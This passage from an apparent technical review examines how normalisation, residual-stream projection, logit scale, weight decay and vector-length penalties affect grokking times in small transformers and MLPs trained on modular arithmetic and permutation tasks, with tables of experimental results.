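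The test rules out normalising the embeddings as a sufficient cause. The LayerNorm model's other differences could still matter: it subtracts the mean, has learned gains and offsets, and normalises later inputs. Truong proposes testing these separately. The final LayerNorm before the unembedding, where there is one, would be a good candidate because it prevents the network from becoming more confident by lengthening its residual stream.

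Singh and colleagues' measurements show that normalisation does not delay every kind of compression. They tracked the effective rank of the vectors that the unembedding reads, rather than that of the embedding matrix. This rank fell earliest in the networks with LayerNorm on the MLP input, which also generalised first. The two findings are compatible because a network can simplify its final vectors while its embeddings still contain many unused directions.

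### Accounting for the different results

Whether a weight norm can affect the timing of grokking through output scale depends partly on whether the network has a final normalisation layer. The equations of Singh and colleagues don't include one, even when they apply LayerNorm to other inputs, so the length of the residual stream still affects the logits. For example, enlarging the embedding enlarges its direct contribution to every logit. If output scale explains the exponential delay, clamping the total norm of these networks should still have a large effect. In the LayerNorm model of Truong and colleagues, the final normalisation layer removes most of the effect of the residual stream's length on the logits.

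The position of the normalisation also explains why it helped in some experiments and hurt in others. Normalising the inputs to the MLP or the values sped up generalisation. Normalising the queries and keys enlarged the attention scores, and whether the network recovered seems to have depended on what else could change. In the networks of Lyle and colleagues, the matrices could not shrink, but decaying the gains was enough for recovery. Networks with the same nominal architecture and weight norm may therefore grok at very different times if one experimenter trains or decays the gains and another fixes them.

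## Fixing the length of residual-stream vectors

Normalisation layers still let a network use vector length to some extent. Yildirim prevented this by rescaling the residual stream itself to length one, with no learned gain. At the lower of two learning rates, one-layer transformers built this way learned modular addition more than 20 times as fast as transformers with LayerNorm, and their test accuracy rose at almost the same time as their training accuracy. But the design also limits the size of the logits, so the speed-up alone does not show that the length of internal vectors causes the delay. Hampton and colleagues did 960 training runs to find out which parts of the design matter.

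### The projected network

Residual projection divides a vector by its length, $\Pi(x)=x/\lVert x\rVert$. Yildirim applied it before each sublayer and after each addition to the residual stream:

$$h_{\text{in}}=\Pi(h),\qquad h_{\text{mid}}=\Pi\big(h_{\text{in}}+\mathrm{Attention}(h_{\text{in}})\big),\qquad h_{\text{out}}=\Pi\big(h_{\text{mid}}+\mathrm{MLP}(h_{\text{mid}})\big).$$

A sublayer can therefore change the direction of the stream but not its length. If it adds a vector pointing the same way as the stream, projection cancels the addition. If it adds a vector of length one at right angles to the stream, the stream turns by 45 degrees.

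The design also rescales each row of the unembedding to length one and multiplies the logits by 10. In the earlier formula for the logits, $\lVert u_c\rVert$ and $\lVert h\rVert$ are then both 1, which leaves

$$z_c=10\cos\phi_c.$$

Every logit lies between −10 and 10, so the network cannot keep lowering its loss by enlarging its logits, the kind of growth that precedes softmax collapse. The other weights can still grow or shrink.

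On addition modulo 113, with ten seeds per setting, the mean grokking times in epochs were:

| Network | Weight decay | $\eta=0.0001$ | $\eta=0.0006$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| LayerNorm | 1 | 54,160 | 7,800 |
| RMSNorm | 1 | 51,240 | 7,300 |
| Projection | 1 | 2,400 | 1,560 |
| Projection | 0 | 2,480 | 820 |

Every run generalised. Without weight decay, projection was about 22 times as fast as LayerNorm at the lower learning rate but only 9.5 times as fast at the higher one, so part of the 22-fold speedup came from a learning rate that was too low for LayerNorm.

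The speed-up was similar for multiplication modulo 113. Networks with LayerNorm took an average of 28,220 epochs to pass 95% test accuracy, and projected networks without decay took 2,200. This comparison is fairer because the LayerNorm networks also had a normalised unembedding and a fixed logit multiplier. It still doesn't control for output scale because, according to Yildirim, the residual stream of the LayerNorm networks could grow and enlarge the logits.

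The projected networks used the same Fourier solution as ordinary ones. When Yildirim restricted the logits to the five strongest frequencies, accuracy on addition stayed at 99.96%.

Weight decay nearly doubled the projected networks' grokking time at the higher learning rate. Yildirim argues that projection makes the output independent of the size of the weights, so decay can keep shrinking them until the effective learning rate becomes too large. The output is independent of the size of the unembedding's rows, and of the embeddings and position vectors if they shrink together. But it does depend on the size of the MLP's output matrix, because halving that matrix halves the MLP's contribution relative to a stream of length one.

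The slowdown is also uncertain. Hampton and colleagues used the same prime, width, learning rate and multiplier and found the opposite. Their projected networks reached 95% test accuracy in 820 epochs with decay and 1,240 without. Yildirim's threshold was apparently 100%, so decay may mainly delay the last few percentage points.

### Task symmetry as an explanation

Yildirim argues that ordinary transformers have more freedom than modular arithmetic requires. A network can use vector length to separate its training examples without learning the structure of the task. Projection leaves only the vectors' directions free to vary, which suits the task because the Fourier solution represents numbers as angles. If this explanation is right, projection should speed up learning only where the solution has a matching symmetry.

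Yildirim also tested projection on the permutation task $S_5$, which, unlike addition, depends on the order of its inputs. Earlier analyses had found that networks solve it with higher-dimensional structures instead of circles. Each network trained for up to 100,000 epochs at a learning rate of 0.001. Eight of ten networks with LayerNorm generalised, and so did eight of ten with RMSNorm. None of the 20 projected networks did, with or without weight decay, although they fitted their training data perfectly. If projection merely made training more stable, it should have helped on $S_5$ too.

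The result shows that the speed-up depends on the task, but the explanation by geometry is weaker. A sphere in 128 dimensions has room for much more than circles, and it can hold a solution for $S_5$. Each permutation $g$ corresponds to a $4\times4$ rotation or reflection matrix $M(g)$, and composing two permutations multiplies their matrices. The 16 entries of any such matrix, written as a vector, have length 2, so dividing by 2 puts all 120 permutations on the unit sphere. The cosine between the composition $ab$ and a candidate answer $c$ is then

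$$\frac{1}{4}\,\mathrm{tr}\big(M(ab)M(c)^\top\big)=\frac{F-1}{4},$$

where $F$ is the number of objects that $ab$ and $c$ send to the same place. The correct answer has $F=5$ and a cosine of 1. Any wrong answer has $F$ of at most 3 and a cosine of at most 0.5. A projected network could therefore pick out the right answer by a wide margin. By comparison, a single Fourier frequency on addition modulo 113 gives the closest wrong answer a cosine above 0.99.

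The constraint must therefore have made the solution harder to learn, not impossible to represent. Yildirim is cautious about this when introducing the test but, after a different kind of normalisation also fails, calls the task "fundamentally incompatible" with simple constraints on length. The projected $S_5$ networks used only one learning rate, so the failure might also depend on the training settings.

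### Separating the parts of the design

Hampton and colleagues trained one-layer networks on addition modulo 113 for each of their sixteen combinations of projection, unembedding, logit multiplier and weight decay, with ten seeds per combination and a limit of 50,000 epochs. Each row below compares networks that differ only in projection. The times are means over successful runs, and all ten runs succeeded unless the table gives another number.

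| Unembedding rows rescaled | Logit multiplier | Weight decay | Without projection | With projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | 1 | Yes | 44,100 (2 of 10) | 4,500 |
| No | 10 | Yes | 21,900 | 2,760 |
| Yes | 1 | Yes | 24,680 | 660 |
| Yes | 10 | Yes | 9,420 | 820 |
| No | 1 | No | None | None |
| No | 10 | No | None | None |
| Yes | 1 | No | None | 911 (9 of 10) |
| Yes | 10 | No | None | 1,240 |

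With weight decay, networks without projection took 8 to 37 times as long. The ratio of 9.8 in the first row leaves out eight failures, so it probably understates the effect. Projection was not necessary for grokking, though, because most networks without it also generalised if they had weight decay.

Projection alone did not make any of the 20 networks generalise. Nearly all of them generalised when either weight decay or rescaled unembedding rows were added. Yildirim reports that projected networks needed a normalised unembedding to train stably, but these results suggest that weight decay can replace that normalisation.

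The successes and failures fit an explanation based on output scale. In the formula for the logits, projection fixes $\lVert h\rVert$ and rescaling the rows fixes $\lVert u_c\rVert$. Without weight decay, fixing only one norm leaves the other free to grow, and all the networks in those settings failed. Fixing both norms limits the size of the logits, and 19 of 20 networks succeeded. Weight decay restrains both norms indirectly. Measuring the logits in the failed runs would test whether logit growth caused the failures.

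The complete published design also has an optional Fourier initialisation, which supplies part of the eventual solution by setting ten of the embedding's 128 dimensions to sines and cosines at five frequencies. In projected networks without decay, it reduced the mean grokking time from 1,240 epochs to 720. Five randomly chosen sets of frequencies gave similar times, between 760 and 880 epochs. Networks with Fourier initialisation but neither projection nor decay never generalised, so some control of the network's size was still necessary.

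Fast generalisation did not require compressed embeddings either. Hampton and colleagues trained ten networks with the complete projected design and ten ordinary ones for 50,000 epochs, and measured how many directions their embeddings used substantially. Both groups started at about 72. By the end, the projected networks used 80 and had all generalised, while the ordinary ones used 23 and only two had generalised. The difference may come from weight decay, which shrinks unused directions and is absent from the projected design.

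### Changing output scale without changing vector length

Projection changes the scale of the outputs whenever it changes the length of the final vector. Projecting an ordinary network's final vector from length 20 to length 1 makes the logits 20 times smaller, unless something else compensates. The matched comparisons therefore don't show whether the speed-up comes from using only directions inside the network or from producing smaller outputs.

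Hampton and colleagues varied the logit multiplier in projected networks with weight decay and rescaled unembedding rows to see how much output scale can affect the timing of grokking. Every vector that reached the unembedding had length one.

| Logit multiplier | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean grokking time | 1,280 | 660 | 580 | 640 | 820 | 2,000 | 5,480 | 7,422 |

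One of the ten runs with a multiplier of 100 failed, and counting it as 50,000 epochs raises their mean to 11,680. That is 14 times the mean for a multiplier of 10, so changing output scale can cause a delay as large as most of the delays caused by removing projection. The means for multipliers from 1 to 10 differ by at most 240 epochs, little more than the 200 epochs between accuracy checks.

A large multiplier lets a network reduce its loss before it has learned a well-separated solution. Suppose the cosine for the correct answer is 0.2 higher than for each of the other 112 answers. With a multiplier of 10, the network gives the correct answer a probability of only 6%, so there is still a substantial gradient towards widening the gap. With a multiplier of 100, the probability is more than 99.9999%, and very little gradient remains.

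At a multiplier of 1, a network can generalise without giving the correct answer a high probability. If the correct answer has a cosine of 1 and all the others have a cosine of 0, its probability is only 2.4%, but it still scores highest, so accuracy is perfect. Networks with this multiplier took an average of 660 epochs to pass 95% accuracy.

Outside the fully bounded setting, a larger multiplier had the opposite effect. For example, in networks with decay and rescaled rows but no projection, raising it from 1 to 10 cut the mean from 24,680 to 9,420 epochs. Those networks could still adjust the length of their final vectors, so a larger multiplier let them produce the same logits from smaller activations. The best multiplier therefore depends on which other magnitudes the network can change.

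Output scale also complicates the comparison with conventional normalisation. Hampton and colleagues gave four sets of networks Fourier initialisation, rescaled unembedding rows, a logit multiplier of 10 and no weight decay. All ten projected networks generalised, but none of the networks with LayerNorm, RMSNorm or no normalisation did. If the last normalisation layer passes vectors of length 11.3 to the unembedding, the logits can reach 113. Projected networks with a multiplier of 100 were slow even with weight decay. RMSNorm without a learned gain is projection multiplied by $\sqrt{128}$, so a fair comparison would fix the gain and divide the logit multiplier by $\sqrt{128}$.

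Separating the two explanations requires networks that rescale only the final vector before the unembedding and leave the rest of the residual stream unconstrained. If these networks grok as quickly as fully projected ones, output scale explains the speed-up. This explanation is plausible because Thilak and colleagues had already found faster generalisation after rescaling only the last layer's inputs and weights, but they did not include a matched network with full projection.

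### Projection and attention

Projection could also speed up grokking by softening attention. With the same weights, attention scores are 128 times smaller for inputs of length 1 than for the inputs of length 11.3 that LayerNorm supplies. Longer residual-stream vectors cannot sharpen attention in a projected network, because projection removes the extra length before the attention step.

The network does not need sharp attention for addition. Yildirim replaced the learned attention weights with a fixed weight of one third for each token, and all ten LayerNorm networks then reached 100% test accuracy without the usual long delay. Their internal vectors could still vary in length before each normalisation, so fixing that length is not the only way to avoid the delay.

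Fixing attention helped the ordinary networks of Hampton and colleagues about as much as projection did. With weight decay and no other modification, the mean grokking time was 4,880 epochs with fixed attention and 4,500 with projection. In the complete projected design, fixing attention reduced the mean only from 720 epochs to 680. This small change is consistent with projection already preventing most of the harm that learned attention can do, but similar times do not prove a shared cause. Applying projection everywhere except at the query and key inputs would show how much of its benefit comes from attention.

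Attention does not explain the failure on $S_5$. With fixed attention, LayerNorm networks reached about 99% accuracy on this task, though they learned no faster than those with learned attention, and projected networks stayed below 4%.

### Failures on subtraction and a smaller prime

The task-symmetry explanation should also cover subtraction, which has almost the same Fourier solution as addition. A network only has to reverse the angle for the second number and score each answer $c$ by $\cos(w_k(a-b-c))$. Yet in Hampton and colleagues' tests, only one of ten networks with the complete projected design passed 95% accuracy on subtraction modulo 113. On multiplication, all ten did, after an average of 1,080 epochs.

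A task with a circular solution is therefore not enough to make the projected design reliable. Unlike addition and multiplication, subtraction and $S_5$ depend on the order of the inputs. Order also affects how much a network can learn from the training data, because one example of addition gives the answer to both $a+b$ and $b+a$. Without an ordinary network trained on the same subtraction data to compare against, it is unclear whether projection caused the failures or the task was harder. The failures were partial, since the best test accuracy averaged 66%.

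None of the ten networks generalised on addition modulo 59. Hampton and colleagues note that they used the same Fourier frequencies for every prime, which might not suit this one. Frequency $k$ gives the same waves as $59-k$ apart from a sign, but the frequencies used (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52) remain distinct, since they are equivalent to 14, 24, 18, 17 and 7.

A shortage of data is a more likely reason. With a prime of 59, 30% of the table is about 1,040 pairs, compared with 3,830 for 113. The best test accuracy was 30.0%, with a standard deviation of 0.9 points across seeds. In a random split, about 30% of the test pairs have their mirror image in the training set, so the networks had probably learned that $a+b=b+a$ and little else. *Intrinsic Task Symmetry Drives Generalization in Algorithmic Tasks* proposes that networks generalise while they acquire the symmetries of a task, but here learning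 one symmetry was evidently not enough for the networks to generalise.

Results from another group support the data explanation. In *Radial Suppression Accelerates Algorithmic Generalization*, Tiwari, Chauhan and Singh (2026) trained MLPs on addition with a softer constraint on vector length. When they trained on 30% of the addition table, the mean grokking time fell from 26,980 epochs at $p=97$ to 17,480 at $p=137$ and 12,260 at $p=211$. A smaller prime therefore makes the task slower to learn at the same training fraction, even when the constraint works.

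### Depth and later losses of generalisation

The advantage of the complete projected design disappeared as Hampton and colleagues added layers. The means below count every failed run as 50,000 epochs.

| Layers | Ordinary: successes | Ordinary: mean | Projected: successes | Projected: mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 of 10 | 48,820 | 10 of 10 | 720 |
| 2 | 10 of 10 | 16,660 | 9 of 10 | 7,140 |
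| 3 | 10 of 10 | 13,060 | 3 of 10 | 36,100 |
| 6 | 10 of 10 | 8,240 | 10 of 10 | 14,060 |
| 9 | 9 of 10 | 17,940 | 2 of 10 | 40,760 |
| 12 | 9 of 10 | 17,320 | 0 of 10 | 50,000 |
| 16 | 10 of 10 | 13,080 | 0 of 10 | 50,000 |

The ordinary network was unusually slow at one layer, which makes the projected design look especially good there. At three layers the projected networks were already slower on average. They recovered at six layers, where all ten succeeded, but none did at 10, 11, 12 or 16.

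Repeated projection may dilute information from earlier layers. If every sublayer adds a vector of length one at right angles to the stream, each projection multiplies the earlier contents by $1/\sqrt2$. After one layer, which contains two sublayers, half the original embedding's length remains, and after ten layers less than a thousandth remains. Without projection, the stream would grow to length $\sqrt{21}$, and the embedding's length would still be 22% of that. A projected network can avoid this dilution by learning to make smaller additions, so the calculation only shows that it is possible. Some of the failures could instead be due to the difference in weight decay, which only the ordinary networks had.

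In shallow networks, the faster learning did not depend on one particular choice of training examples. Hampton and colleagues repeated the comparison on five splits of the addition table, with five seeds each. At one layer, all 25 projected networks passed 95% accuracy, compared with 8 of 25 ordinary ones. At two layers, every network in both groups passed 95%, after an average of 1,608 epochs with projection and 18,368 without.

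Some two-layer networks later lost their ability to generalise. Seven of the 25 projected networks fell to 95% or below at a later check, compared with 22 of the ordinary ones. But at epoch 50,000 only 20 projected networks were above 95%, compared with 23 ordinary ones. This difference could easily be due to chance, since only five matched pairs had one network above the threshold and the other not. The ordinary network was above it in four of those pairs and the projected network in one.

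Most of the ordinary networks that relapsed also lost accuracy on their training data at some point, but six of the seven projected networks relapsed only on the test data. All five projected networks that finished below the threshold still had perfect training accuracy. Limiting vector length evidently does not prevent a network from moving to a solution that fits the training examples but generalises poorly. At one layer, only one of the 25 projected networks relapsed, and it had recovered by the end.

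### Penalties on vector length

Instead of fixing vector lengths exactly, an experimenter can penalise them for differing from a target. For a vector $h$ with $d$ entries, Tiwari and colleagues add

$$\frac{\lambda}{d}\left(\lVert h\rVert-\sqrt d\right)^2=\lambda\left(\frac{\lVert h\rVert}{\sqrt d}-1\right)^2$$

to the training loss. The target length $\sqrt d$ keeps the typical size of an entry near 1 at any width. In MLPs, they apply the penalty to the inputs of the ReLU units. In transformers, they apply it to the output of each sublayer, so it restrains what a sublayer adds but not the total length of the residual stream.

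When trained on half the table for addition modulo 97, MLPs with the penalty took 2,460 epochs to grok, about six times faster than the 15,540 epochs for MLPs with a weight decay of 0.1. For transformers that already had LayerNorm, the penalty cut the time from 8,000 epochs to 5,200, a speed-up of only about 1.5 times.

The size of the speed-up in the MLP is uncertain. Tiwari and colleagues call a weight decay of 0.1 strong, but it is a tenth of the standard value in the other experiments. If grokking time were inversely proportional to decay, as *Omnigrok* found, an MLP without the penalty would grok in about 1,550 epochs at a decay of 1. The paper also gives two times for what appears to be the same MLP with the penalty, 2,460 epochs in one comparison and 6,167 in another. The higher figure would reduce the speed-up to 2.5-fold. There is better evidence that the penalty speeds up grokking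 at all, because it did so at three primes and several training fractions.

The penalty in the 960-run study had a target length of one:

$$\lambda\left(\lVert h\rVert-1\right)^2.$$

Hampton and colleagues tried eight strengths from 0.001 to 100, with ten seeds at each, and none of the 80 networks passed 95%. Tiwari and colleagues got their best results at 0.05, which is within the range that failed with the shorter target. The strengths are comparable because both formulas measure the difference from the target as a fraction of the target.

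The target length probably matters. In the MLPs of Tiwari and colleagues, halving the target raised the grokking time from 2,460 to 8,200 epochs. At a width of 128, a target of one is 11 times smaller than $\sqrt d$. The two studies also penalised different vectors and computed their outputs differently, so the failures do not show that an exact constraint is better than a penalty. Testing the constraint and the penalty with the same radius, in the same places and with the same unembedding would settle this.

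The penalised MLPs may also be an exception to the idea that a network must have some limit on its logits. With Adam and no weight decay, they grokked after 9,200 epochs, compared with 78,000 without the penalty, although nothing directly limited their output weights. The projected transformers did not grok within 50,000 epochs in the corresponding setting. The MLPs trained on half the table, compared with 30% for the transformers, which may have let the MLPs generalise before their outputs grew too large.

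Tiwari and colleagues attribute the faster grokking to updates that change the direction of internal vectors more than their length. They acknowledge that their evidence is correlational, because the penalty also changed how many directions the vectors used and how sharply curved the loss was. The penalty cut the training a 10-million-parameter language model needed to learn three-digit addition from 22,500 steps to 9,800. On a small collection of Shakespeare's writing, it gave no speed-up and slightly worsened the loss.

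### Fixed vector lengths in language models

Language models can also train faster with vectors of fixed length. In *nGPT*, Loshchilov, Hsieh and colleagues (2024) normalised the weight vectors as well as the residual stream, and added learned step sizes and learned scales for the logits. Their models, with up to a billion parameters, needed 4 to 20 times fewer training steps than an ordinary transformer, although each step took 60–80% longer. In *Training nGPT*, Loshchilov and Ginsburg (2026) reached the same loss with about half the training text in a 30-billion-parameter model, but they also changed the optimiser and other parts of the training recipe. These gains are not evidence about grokking, because the design lowered training and validation loss together, and a model can improve faster on both without ever having had a delay between them.
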